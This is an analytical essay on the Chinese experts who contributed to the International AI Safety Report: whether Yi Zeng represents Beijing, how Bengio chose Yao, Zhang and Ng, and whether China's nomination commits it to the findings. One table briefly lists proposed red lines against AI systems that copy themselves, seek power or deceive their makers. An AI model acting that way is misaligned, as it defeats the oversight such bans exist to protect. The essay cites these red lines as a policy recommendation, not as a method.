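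But the panel members named in the 2026 author list include Christian Busch and Ahmet Halit Hatip. According to the UK government's list, in July 2025 Busch worked in a Swiss federal department and Hatip was a director general in a Turkish ministry, so neither is independent of his government in the ordinary sense. "Independent" must mean something weaker here, perhaps that no single government controlled the report. If the word applies to Busch and Hatip, it can't show that Zeng takes no instructions from Beijing.

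The term "representative" can be just as broad. The Australian government's page for the January 2025 edition calls Bronwyn Fox "Australia's representative", but also credits the report to independent experts. The edition itself lists her affiliation as the University of New South Wales. In China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, Yifan Xu (2026) wrote of experts "nominated or supported by" more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. This wording suggests that China had a part in choosing or backing experts, but not that any of them spoke for it.

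The rules do not include a statement that members serve in a personal capacity, which international bodies often use to rule out government instructions. The UN set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit, and Zeng was a member. According to the United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), the Chinese edition of that body's final report, members took part as individuals and not as representatives of their organisations. CTV News reported that members of the UN's new scientific panel also serve in a personal capacity.

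The British rules contain no such promise, but they don't require members to speak for a government either. Each country could therefore decide whether its member would be a government representative or an independent scientist.

### Zeng's posts in China and abroad

Zeng works at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation. He directs its Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab and its centre for AI ethics and governance. He also teaches in the School of Future Technology and the School of Humanities at the academy's university, according to his profile on his laboratory's BrainCog website.

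Besides the Beijing institute where he is dean, Zeng runs a second AI safety organisation, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, according to *Professor Yi Zeng*, a profile by RAI UK, a British research programme on responsible AI. ("Superalignment" is the problem of keeping AI systems much more capable than humans in line with human interests.) The profile does not mention who funds either organisation.

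The fullest record of his outside roles is BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, which has 20 entries. Four are with national bodies in China:

- member of the National Governance Committee of Next Generation Artificial Intelligence, under the Ministry of Science and Technology, since 2019 (other profiles call him a board member)
- board member of the AI committee of the national committee on science and technology ethics, since 2020
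- invited expert at a research centre of the same ministry, since 2018
- consultation expert for China's national commission for UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, since 2020

The list also includes expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization, an advisory council at Oxford, and the board of advisors of the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute. Two other profiles mention work on military AI. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research lists him as a non-resident senior fellow, and *GC REAIM Commissioner*, published by the Hague think tank HCSS, lists him as a member of an international commission on responsible military AI.

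Most of the public evidence therefore bears on his nomination and employment.

| Question | Answer for Zeng | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominated him? | The Chinese government; the ministry or agency is unknown | Panel list of January 2025 |
| Who employs him? | The Chinese Academy of Sciences | Panel lists and his own profiles |
| Can anyone instruct him? | Unknown | No public mandate or terms of appointment |
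| In whose name does he speak? | Unknown | No rule on the point and no known statement by him |

#### The nominating body

No public document in English or Chinese appears to name the Chinese body that nominated Zeng. The panel lists don't name a ministry as the nominator for any other country either.

The Ministry of Science and Technology is the most likely to have chosen Zeng. Zeng has advised it since 2018, and China's representative at Bletchley was one of its vice ministers, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. But the foreign ministry could have made the choice, or the Chinese Academy of Sciences could have if the government passed the request on.

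#### His own account of the role

Zeng does not seem to have publicly described his role on the panel in either language. It isn't among the 20 entries on his laboratory's list, whose latest starting date is 2024, when the panel began work. It is also missing from his profiles by RAI UK, UNIDIR and SCAI, the last of which was published in April 2025, more than a year after the panel was formed. All of these mention the UN advisory body.

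The omission is hard to interpret. He may consider the panel minor compared with a UN appointment, or he may prefer not to advertise a seat his government nominated him for. The profiles may also have been copied from one another.

Zeng comes closest to describing himself in a joint statement on the role of researchers in AI governance. He issued it in 2025 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, at the launch of a research network, according to the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University. In the Chinese text on the lab's website, the two say researchers should take a neutral, responsible and long-term view, help make policy and guard ethical limits. Zeng's ideal researcher thus works with governments without taking sides, but the statement is about researchers in general and is not evidence of how he behaved on the panel.

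### How the other countries filled their seats

The members from the 30 countries on the January 2025 list fall into three groups, according to the post printed there. The list often gives only an employer, so the job titles come from the list of July 2025 where the same person still held the seat. The rule is as follows:

- A *serving official* works in a ministry, a government department or a head of government's office, in a post that is not advisory.
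- An *adviser or agency official* holds a government advisory post, sits on an official advisory body, or works for a public agency outside the ministries.
- An *academic or private member* works for a university, a research institute, a company or a similar organisation, even if the state funds it.

| Group | Countries and posts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Serving official | France (national AI coordinator), Kenya (ICT ministry), Switzerland (economics and research department), Türkiye (industry ministry), United Arab Emirates (prime minister's office), United States (Department of Commerce) | 6 |
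| Adviser or agency official | Canada (chief science adviser), Ireland (research funder), Israel (innovation authority), Italy (legal expert for an undersecretary), Netherlands (government policy council), New Zealand (ministry science adviser), Nigeria (adviser to a minister), Rwanda (technology policy centre), Saudi Arabia (data and AI authority), Singapore (media and data agency), Ukraine (expert committee on AI), United Kingdom (department's chief scientific adviser) | 12 |
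| Academic or private | Australia (university), Brazil (university), Chile (university), China (Chinese Academy of Sciences), Germany (AI research centre), India (institute of technology), Indonesia (research and industry body), Japan (Sony), Mexico (LobsterTel), Philippines (CirroLytix), South Korea (university), Spain (research institute) | 12 |

Of the other 29 countries, 18 chose an official, an adviser or someone from a public agency, and 11 chose an academic or private member. The UN, the EU and the OECD, which are not in the table, nominated their own staff.

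Some placements are debatable. Singapore's member helps run a government agency and could count as a serving official. The Dutch member is a research fellow at a council that advises the government, so he could go with the academics. Rwanda's centre is hard to place from its name alone. Moving all three would give seven officials, nine advisers or agency officials and 14 academic or private members.

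China put a researcher on the panel, as Germany, India and Brazil did, while the United States and Switzerland sent officials. China's choice was therefore ordinary, and a country's political system evidently doesn't determine which kind of member it sends.

The table is less reliable for Zeng himself, because it depends on which of a person's posts the list gives. Ukraine's member counts as an adviser because the list gives his seat on an expert committee on AI. Zeng sits on a comparable committee in China, but the list gives his academy instead. If his committee seat counted, he would move to the middle group, and academics from other countries might move too if all their posts were known.

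Andrea Monti of Italy changed groups in this way. The interim report listed him under a university, and eight months later he appeared as a legal expert for an undersecretary of state. Fox moved the other way, from Australia's national science agency to a university, and kept her seat.

### The argument that Zeng represents the government

The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. The Chinese government nominated Zeng.
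2. A Chinese state institution pays him.
3. He holds official advisory posts.
4. A person with these ties speaks for the government on the panel.

If all four are true, Zeng is a government representative. His nomination, salary and posts are matters of record, so the dispute is about how much they prove and whether having such ties means he speaks for the state.

Beijing nominated Zeng, which shows that it found him acceptable, but it may have let him work independently afterwards. Governments also nominated a Sony executive and a businessman from the Philippines, so a nominee is not necessarily a government representative.

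A defender of the argument can answer that a government doesn't need to instruct someone it chose for his views. It can also nominate someone else later. Under the 2024 rules, panel membership should be reviewed after every AI safety summit, and both the United States and the United Arab Emirates had a new member by July 2025. A nominee who wants to stay therefore has some reason to avoid annoying the ministry that chose him.

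This is a good point about incentives, but it applies to every member whom a government can replace. The risk of being replaced makes Zeng's comments somewhat less likely to embarrass the Chinese government, but it doesn't mean he is speaking for the government.

Brazil's member works at the University of São Paulo and India's at an Indian Institute of Technology. Both institutions are public, but few people would infer from their employment that these professors speak for their governments.

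The Communist Party has its own organisation inside Chinese research institutes, and academics there have less protection if they offend the authorities. Zeng's employment is therefore a stronger reason to doubt his independence than his Brazilian or Indian colleague's is. It shows that the state could put pressure on him, but not that it did.

The likelihood of such pressure depends on what Beijing had to gain from it. Panel comments are confidential and many probably concern technical wording, so a ministry would have less reason to supervise them than a speech at the UN. But a secretariat hosted by the British government collates the comments, so Chinese officials would not consider them private.

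**Official posts.** Zeng's job as an adviser is to tell the ministry what he thinks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes leading Chinese AI scientists as policy entrepreneurs, who work between science and the state and try to win officials over to their ideas. If this describes Zeng, his agreement with the government could mean that he persuaded it.

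His posts still matter because someone who has sat on a national committee for AI governance since 2019 knows the official position in detail and may have helped to shape it. He would find it awkward to contradict that position in front of British officials, even if nobody had told him not to.

No mandate for Zeng to speak for the Chinese state is public, nor is any remark by him that he was giving China's view. Without such direct evidence, those who argue that he speaks for the state may point to his vocabulary. In November 2025 he presented a report on global AI governance at the World Internet Conference, a forum that China's internet regulator organises, according to AI Safety in China. The report starts from the vision of "a community with a shared future for humankind" and calls for a system centred on the United Nations, according to China Daily (2025). Both are standard themes of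 Chinese diplomacy.

But Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work jointly with Zeng, and about 40 experts from Chinese and foreign institutions contributed. The phrases don't show that Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, represents the Chinese government. They may have been needed to publish at that conference. Many people outside China also want the UN to have the central role.

China's behaviour at Bletchley is mild evidence against this last premise. It sent a vice minister to speak for it there, but chose a professor for the panel when it could have named an official, as the United States did. The evidence is only mild because governments often send ministers to summits and specialists to technical panels, and they can instruct specialists too.

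The argument shows that Zeng has closer ties to his state than some panel members have to theirs, and that he has good reasons to be careful, but not that anyone briefs him or that he speaks for anyone else.

### The argument that Zeng is independent

The opposite case also has a gap between its evidence and its conclusion:

1. Zeng is a working scientist.
2. He has expressed views of his own, some of which go beyond official positions.
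3. He has served elsewhere in a personal capacity.
4. A person with this record gives the panel his own judgement, free of instructions.

Zeng has a laboratory and researches brain-inspired AI, so he can judge a draft on its technical merits. But his expertise does not show that he is free from government instructions. Canada's member is also a scientist, and her job is to advise the Canadian government.

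The best example of Zeng giving his own views predates the panel. In July 2023 he briefed the UN Security Council on AI and spoke about the risk of human extinction and keeping humans in charge of decisions on nuclear weapons, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*. China has a permanent seat on the Council and its own ambassador to speak for it, so Zeng was not there as its delegate.

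Official statements have been more restrained. The Bletchley Declaration, which China joined that November, lists "issues of control" among the risks of frontier AI. In a 2026 speech quoted by MIRI, President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Three years earlier, Zeng was already making a related but starker claim about extinction.

Zeng also signed the statements from three meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The participants in Beijing recommended red lines for AI development, and those in Venice called AI safety a "global public good", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Western scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton also signed the Beijing and Venice statements, so these were not drafted as Chinese government positions.

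A remark Zeng made in September 2024 is more ambiguous. China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024) reports him saying that preventing AI risks is about dangers that each country faces and cannot fully foresee, not about countries competing for international influence. He may have been gently criticizing all the major powers, including China. But he was speaking at a Beijing seminar on an official cyberspace slogan and didn't single out China, so he could equally have been criticizing its rivals.

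The evidence shows that Zeng does more than repeat official texts. It would be much stronger evidence of his independence if he had publicly opposed his government on something, because contradicting the official line is much riskier than going further in the same direction. He does not criticise a specific Chinese policy in any of these statements.

Zeng was on the panel by May 2024, within ten months of his speech at the Security Council, so his views on extinction were already public when Beijing nominated him. Beijing may have been willing to send a scientist who would speak freely, or it may have seen nothing in those views that could hurt it.

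Zeng's service on the UN advisory body somewhat supports the case for his independence. He had the same employer and the same government then, and he served as an individual under the body's terms of membership, so he plausibly approached the panel in the same way. But the UN's terms don't apply to the panel, which has different rules and where governments nominate the members.

Nothing public confirms that Zeng was free of instructions, and it is hard to see what could. Any instructions from a ministry would almost certainly be confidential, so the lack of a public trace doesn't show whether he received any. A written assurance from Beijing, or a clause like the UN's, would at least give him and others a commitment to appeal to.

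The missing assurance matters more on some subjects than on others. On loss of control, Zeng's stated views are now so close to his government's that an instructed comment might look much like an independent one. Any comments he made on passages where the science could embarrass the government, such as an assessment of AI-enabled surveillance or of weak safeguards in Chinese models, would be the best test of his independence.

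## The Chinese advisers and the writer chosen by the chair

Bengio, as chair, chose Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Kwan Yee Ng to take part in the report, and no government had to nominate them. The Chinese government can replace Yi Zeng, its nominee, but has no formal control over these three. It could still pressure them, since Yao and Zhang work for a state university and Ng works for an organisation in Beijing.

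Bengio does not seem to have explained publicly why he chose any of them. Yao and Zhang had founded a series of meetings on AI safety with him just before he became chair, which strongly suggests why he chose them. It is less clear how Ng came to join the project.

### Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang

Yao is the only person working in China who has won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its newer College of AI, and he also heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research organisation. According to Singer and colleagues, graduates of his undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, the "Yao Class", go on to some of China's leading AI start-ups and research institutions.

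In 2024 President Xi Jinping praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. Yao has warned about the dangers of AI in China as well as abroad. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

Zhang has closer ties to industry. He was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Without a declaration of interests, readers can't tell whether he still has a financial stake in any AI company.

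Zhang's institute also describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a title for people who are not Chinese citizens. He counts as a Chinese expert here because he works at Tsinghua.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, scientists from China, the West and elsewhere met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had convened the meeting, the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Within days, the British government had appointed Bengio to lead the report.

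IDAIS has held five dialogues so far, and each produced a joint statement. Its website describes the first four, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

| Meeting | Date | What the statement called for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 31 October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Bans on AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
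| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | International agreements for AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify them |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, verifiable international red lines, and systems that are safe by design |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Joint efforts by states to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

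The Safe AI Forum, a non-governmental organisation, runs the dialogues and says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. Yao's Qi Zhi Institute was a partner in the Shanghai meeting. In March 2026 the forum's chief executive, Fynn Heide, led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua to discuss AI safety.

The dialogues also give the scientists access to senior Chinese officials and company executives, to whom they presented their statement in both Beijing and Shanghai. The organisers say the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the proposed red lines, but this shows only a polite reception and doesn't mean the officials adopted the proposal.

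The London statement was the most specific about timing. It predicted that within a year, people with little technical skill and no government backing would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. The signatories, who included all four founders, wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They thought voluntary promises were not enough and wanted a legal agreement to set these rules. They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

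These are policy recommendations, which the International AI Safety Report does not make. Yao, Zhang and Bengio express their policy views elsewhere, and a reader can't assume that the report supports a position just because all three hold it.

### Whether Bengio chose people who agreed with him

Yao and Zhang had publicly shared Bengio's worries about extreme risks before he became chair, which suggests that he chose them partly for this reason. Some further evidence is that his three co-founders of the dialogues (Yao, Zhang and Russell) all became senior advisers and have served on every main edition.

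Both of the interim report's senior advisers from mainland China, Yao and Zhang, had signed the Oxford statement. Only three of the other 24 senior advisers had signed it: Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Edward Felten of Princeton.

Yao and Bengio also co-wrote, with others, "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, three days after the interim report came out. The article warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Bengio thus knew Yao as a collaborator when he needed an adviser in China.

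But one would also expect these facts if Bengio had simply chosen people he knew and trusted. He had little time to recruit, since the interim report came out about six months after his appointment. Yao's reputation would have made him an obvious choice even if the two had never met. Zhang is one of many prominent Chinese AI researchers, so his work with Bengio probably mattered more in his case.

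There may also have been few suitable candidates in China. Zeng, whom Beijing chose for the panel, had signed the Oxford statement too. Three of the four signatories with posts in mainland China went on to contribute to the report: Zeng and two people whom Bengio appointed. The fourth was Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. If Beijing and Bengio, an independent chair, both drew on this small group, the overlap doesn't show that Bengio was screening people for their opinions.

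He clearly didn't do so for the advisers as a whole, since 21 of the 26 had not signed. One of them was Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe.

Bengio's work with Yao and Zhang most likely helped to get them appointed. It is impossible to tell whether their views mattered separately, because people generally co-found meetings on AI risk only if they are worried about it. Separating the two explanations would require a list of the people Bengio considered and passed over, which he has not published.

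Members of this circle have kept working together. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a document on AI safety research, lists Yao and Zhang among its contributors and Ng among its writing coordinators. Its lead writers include Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, who have both also worked on the International AI Safety Report. But this later collaboration is weak evidence of how Bengio chose his team in 2024, because working on the report may itself have brought some of these people together.

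### Kwan Yee Ng and Concordia AI

Ng, the only writer from a mainland Chinese organisation, studied international relations at the London School of Economics and Peking University, where she later worked with Wang Jisi, a scholar of foreign policy. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, she manages Concordia AI's work with the United Nations, the AI summits and "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. Unlike Yao and Zhang, who are computer scientists, she has a background in policy.

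Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI, which organises discussions of AI safety in China and publishes research on the subject, much of it for foreign readers. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Concordia published its best-known work, a report of over 150 pages on the state of AI safety in China. Tse and Ng discussed it in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast interview released just before the interim report.

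Tse said that Chinese specialists followed European law and OpenAI's safety research every day, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about similar work in China. Concordia AI wanted to close this gap. It had also publicly argued that Britain should invite China to the Bletchley summit, which Tse attended.

This may explain how Ng joined the writing group. In early 2024 Bengio needed writers for an international report, and Concordia AI had just published what Tse believed was the first comprehensive English-language survey of AI safety in China. But no public document confirms that the survey led to her appointment, and she didn't sign the Oxford, Beijing or Venice statements.

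#### Funding

The host of the Carnegie Council interview introduced Concordia AI as independent. It is a social enterprise, which usually means a business with a social purpose, so it may earn at least part of its income from fees. A full list of its clients and donors does not seem to be public.

The missing information matters because Ng's possible conflicts of interest depend on who pays her employer. A grant from a foundation concerned about extreme risks would raise different questions from a consulting contract with a Chinese AI company or a ministry. There is no public evidence that any such funding influenced her work on the report.

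#### Her sections of the report

Neither Ng's profile at Oxford nor the interviewer's introduction mentions which sections she worked on, and the report's contributor lists don't either.

When the second edition came out, the University of Cambridge announced that Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student there, had co-authored the section "Current Capabilities". Concordia AI or Ng could presumably also announce which part she worked on. Until then, a reader may guess from her expertise that it was risk management or international policy, but that guess could be wrong.

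### Whether scholars at Chinese state universities can be independent

Some readers will doubt that anyone at a Chinese public university can judge a politically sensitive subject independently. Singer and colleagues offer some support for this view. They write that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national aims. Academics are also one of the main ways policy ideas reach the leadership. Tsinghua is especially close to the government.

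The China AI Safety and Development Association gives the objection a more specific basis. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Its website described its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with such institutes, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

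The association is a network of eight existing organisations, including Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng's institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All eight are under state supervision, but DigiChina found no clear sign that the association itself was a government office. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads a centre at Tsinghua, said the association had government support. Singer and colleagues studied it a few months later and still couldn't establish its exact relationship with the government. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own.

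"Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be a way to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

The three experts have quite different links to it:

- **Yao** spoke at its launch, and Singer and colleagues count him among the people who helped to build it. He heads the Qi Zhi Institute, which is one of its members and co-hosted the launch, and the association's contact address is at Tsinghua.
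- **Zhang** works at Tsinghua, but Singer and colleagues do not include him among the people who built the association.
- **Ng** has no known role in it, and Concordia AI is not one of the eight members.

The objection is therefore strongest against Yao. Since early 2025 he has advised the chair of an independent scientific report while helping an association that claims to represent China abroad. He could reasonably do both if he keeps the roles apart, but outsiders can't see how he does that. The overlap can't have affected the interim report, and the association was launched two weeks after the first full edition came out.

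#### The reply

Yao's warnings came before the association. He signed the Oxford statement more than 15 months before its launch, so it is hard to argue that the association gave him his views. According to Singer and colleagues, the influence ran mainly in the other direction. In their view, the policy entrepreneurs behind the association appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks, while the government backed it mostly to get a place in international discussions.

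The London statement is better evidence of independence, because parts of it could be inconvenient for Chinese companies. Yao and Zhang endorsed delaying the release of some powerful models and said delays mattered most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. Many of the leading developers of such models are Chinese. Fu had taken a more favourable view of open-source models in February 2025, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Zhang's institute published the passage on delays in Chinese as well as English, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), so it was not only for foreign readers.

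Ng both defended and criticised China in the podcast. She argued that its leadership was genuinely concerned about AI safety and that Western commentators underestimated this. But she said that Chinese companies had been more passive than Western ones in policing themselves on the most advanced models, and that China was not using its registry of algorithms to reduce the risks from those models.

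This evidence is inconclusive. The London statement does not criticise any specific Chinese policy, and a scholar can criticise companies in general without much political risk. Yao and Zhang hold senior posts partly because the authorities find them acceptable, so Chinese scholars with less welcome opinions may never become well known enough for Bengio to consider them.

Still, working for a state university isn't enough to disqualify them. The claim that Chinese academics *cannot* be independent is too strong, because it would rule out everything they say as evidence. What Yao and Zhang have said about extreme risks over several years is consistent with giving their own judgement. As with Zeng, there is much less evidence on questions where an honest answer could embarrass Beijing.

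### Whether Bengio's choices were too narrow

The opposite objection is that these experts are too close to Bengio rather than to Beijing. Yao and Zhang founded the dialogues with him, and Ng works for an organisation devoted to AI safety. Relying on them may give the impression that Chinese experts generally share Bengio's concerns.

Singer and colleagues write that the association's supporters hold a minority position in Chinese AI policy, which remains focused on development and competitiveness. Until 2023, Chinese regulators worried mostly about "content security", meaning that AI should not produce politically unwelcome material. Officials then turned to economic growth, even as more Chinese researchers began to study catastrophic risks. None of Bengio's three choices is known mainly for arguing that these risks are exaggerated or that China should put growth first.

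The wider public also seems less worried than the experts. Ng said in the interview that people in China generally thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, though the data Concordia AI could find was weak. Leading Chinese scientists and policy advisers had expressed far more concern about the most advanced systems.

Bengio can reply that senior advisers are supposed to contribute expertise on AI risk and don't have to reflect the balance of opinion in their country. Yao and Zhang also have different backgrounds, since Zhang has run a large technology company and Yao has spent his career in research.

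This defence is fair for each appointment but weaker for the selection as a whole. Bengio appointed Narayanan as a senior adviser and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, another prominent sceptic, as a writer for both full editions, so the American contributors include scientists who doubt the most alarming forecasts as well as others who take them seriously. The Chinese contributors he appointed show no comparable range of views.

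The chair could hardly have covered every school of thought with only two Chinese advisers and one Chinese writer. But he kept Yao and Zhang for all three main editions while replacing many other advisers, so he had several chances to add a Chinese sceptic. A sceptic could have told the writers which claims about extreme risk many Chinese researchers find unconvincing, and why.

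## Whether the nomination commits the Chinese government to the findings

Nominating Yi Zeng did not commit the Chinese government to anything in the report. The government agreed at Bletchley that the report should be written, and it has had a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel for every main edition. There is no public sign that it has endorsed the findings or changed a policy because of them.

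### Nominating, supporting, endorsing and acting

A government can nominate an expert to advise on a report, support the report's existence, endorse its findings, or act on them, and it can do any of these without the others. For example, New Zealand has had a panel member since the interim report, although it isn't among the countries the UK government attached to the founding statement. A government could also tighten its rules after reading the report without publicly praising it.

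| Act | What would count as evidence | The record for China |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating an expert | A panel list with the country's nominee | Yes, for all three main editions |
| Supporting the report's existence | The government's agreement to the project | Yes in 2023, and only indirect evidence since |
| Endorsing the findings | An official statement that the government accepts them | None known |
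| Acting on the findings | A policy document or official that gives the report as a reason | None known |

The evidence for China's support is the founding statement of November 2023, which covered only one report, due before the next summit. No similar public agreement exists for the second edition. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) wrote that it had agreed with "participating countries" to continue providing the secretariat. China was presumably one of them, though the British page doesn't name the countries.

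At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. China did not sign. The signatories agreed to align their policies partly through shared reports such as the International AI Safety Report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI*. China's absence means little because so few countries signed.

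A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement. Of the 30 countries with a seat on the panel, only China, Brazil and Ireland are not among those 27. All three still had nominees in 2026, so a government may nominate an expert without being willing to have its minister endorse a text.

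### The disclaimers and the lack of an approval step

In every edition, the disclaimer covers both the contributors and the governments that supported the report's development. The firm wording, "does not represent the views", appears in Bengio's interim report, the first full edition and the October 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*).

A month later, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) added the word "necessarily", which allows that a government might agree with the report. Even so, a reader can't attribute the findings to any government on the list.

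The disclaimers mean only that readers shouldn't treat the text as anyone's official position. They don't show who disagrees with it, since they also cover Bengio, who presumably agrees with most of it. The same disclaimers could appear even if Beijing accepted every finding.

The report's procedure is better evidence of whether the nomination commits China to the findings. Under the UK government's rules of February 2024, no government approves or signs the text. Governments do approve IPCC summaries, and a government that has approved one would find it awkward to disown. The published rules required no comparable decision from China about the AI report.

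The absence of a Chinese dissent does not mean that China has tacitly consented to the findings, even though it chose to take part and its nominee could read the near-final text and ask for a printed dissent. Silence amounts to consent only where everyone understands it that way, and the disclaimers rule that out. Nominating Zeng also did not commit the government to agreeing with his decisions. The right to dissent belongs to him as the panel member, and it is unclear whether he speaks for his government at all.

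The forewords contain examples of government approval. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, wrote in the interim report that the series would provide "vital groundwork for global collaboration". The French and British ministers called the January 2025 edition, which the UK government published, a "landmark report". India's Ashwini Vaishnaw went further in 2026, writing that "our global risk management frameworks are still immature" and that the gaps in the evidence needed attention, which comes close to endorsing a finding in his own name.

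No Chinese minister has contributed a foreword, so there is no Chinese text like Vaishnaw's. The forewords came from ministers of Britain and of the countries hosting the summits. China has not hosted a summit, so the lack of a Chinese foreword is not a snub by either side.

### The members' task of promoting the findings

The nomination still suggests some willingness to be involved with the report, because under the 2024 rules a country takes part by nominating someone and can choose not to. According to the UK government's panel list of July 2025, the panel "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries".

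Promoting the report is the closest thing to a commitment in any official description, but that task falls to the panel, not to the governments that nominated its members. There is no sign that Beijing agreed to it. The 2024 rules don't include it, and in the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues mention only the panel's advice and technical feedback. Officials could also reject the report after a panel member promotes it to them.

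It is unclear whether Zeng has promoted the report, but Chinese readers could hear of it in other ways. China Daily covered the 2026 edition, and Xu told its readers that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Three weeks after the report's publication, Liu and Yuan, two research assistants at CGAIG, an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote a commentary on it, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026). Coverage in a state newspaper suggests that the authorities didn't mind the publicity, but neither article is a government statement.

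No Chinese ministry appears to have made a public statement about the nomination, in English or Chinese, though a short notice on a ministry's website may exist and would be easy to miss. Without such a statement, there is no Chinese account of what the Chinese government thought it was agreeing to, and the official descriptions of its role come from the British government and the report itself.

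### The American withdrawal

The United States is the best test of what a nomination commits a government to, because it had a member on the panel and then left. By July 2025, Abby Warren, deputy general counsel for AI and technology at the Department of Commerce, had replaced Saif Khan as the American member. The United States is the only country missing from the panel's member list in the 2026 edition.

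The lack of a nominee in July 2025 probably does not explain a country's absence from the 2026 list, because Australia and the Philippines had no nominee then and both are on the list.

When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support the final version, though he said it had given feedback on earlier ones. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision, and the reason is still unclear. The Trump administration may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, as it did with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

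Warren's name appeared on the list more than five months after Trump took office. Seven months later, his administration refused to endorse the report. Her appointment may have been a routine replacement that no senior official thought about, but she was a government lawyer whose job was to advise the department on AI. If her nomination didn't commit the US government to the findings, a professor's nomination is unlikely to commit the Chinese government.

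The first full edition supports the same conclusion. The writers finished it on 5 December 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and it came out on 29 January 2025, nine days after Donald Trump's inauguration. The United States was on the panel list, but that clearly didn't mean the new president had endorsed the findings. China has had no such change of government, but its listing is no better evidence of endorsement.

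#### What there was to sign

Bengio's remark that the United States would not "sign" is puzzling, because the published rules have no signing step and the 2026 edition's table of contents lists no signature page. The secretariat may have asked each government, or each nominee, whether the country wanted to be listed. Someone on the Chinese side would then have said yes, probably after seeing a late draft. Agreeing to have China named in this edition would be a new decision, and somewhat more of a commitment than the original nomination.

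"Sign" may also have been loose wording for an American request to be left off. In that case the other countries may have stayed on the list by default, and China may not have decided anything. Public documents don't show which happened. Even if China said yes, it agreed to appear in a document with a disclaimer about its views.

### How the press and the British government described China's part

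News of the American refusal led to an overstatement about China. TIME's newsletter *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials and the Business of Pharma*, published the same day as the 2026 edition, describes the report as "intergovernmental" and "cosigned by 30 governments and international organizations including China". Neither description fits, because governments did not write the report and no government's signature is public. Readers of the newsletter would think China had formally accepted the findings.

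*First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, a UK government press release from January 2025, describes the report as "mandated by more than 30 countries including France, China and the United States". "Mandated" is defensible, since a country can mandate a report without approving its findings, but "more than 30" is too high because the founding list has 29 countries and the EU.

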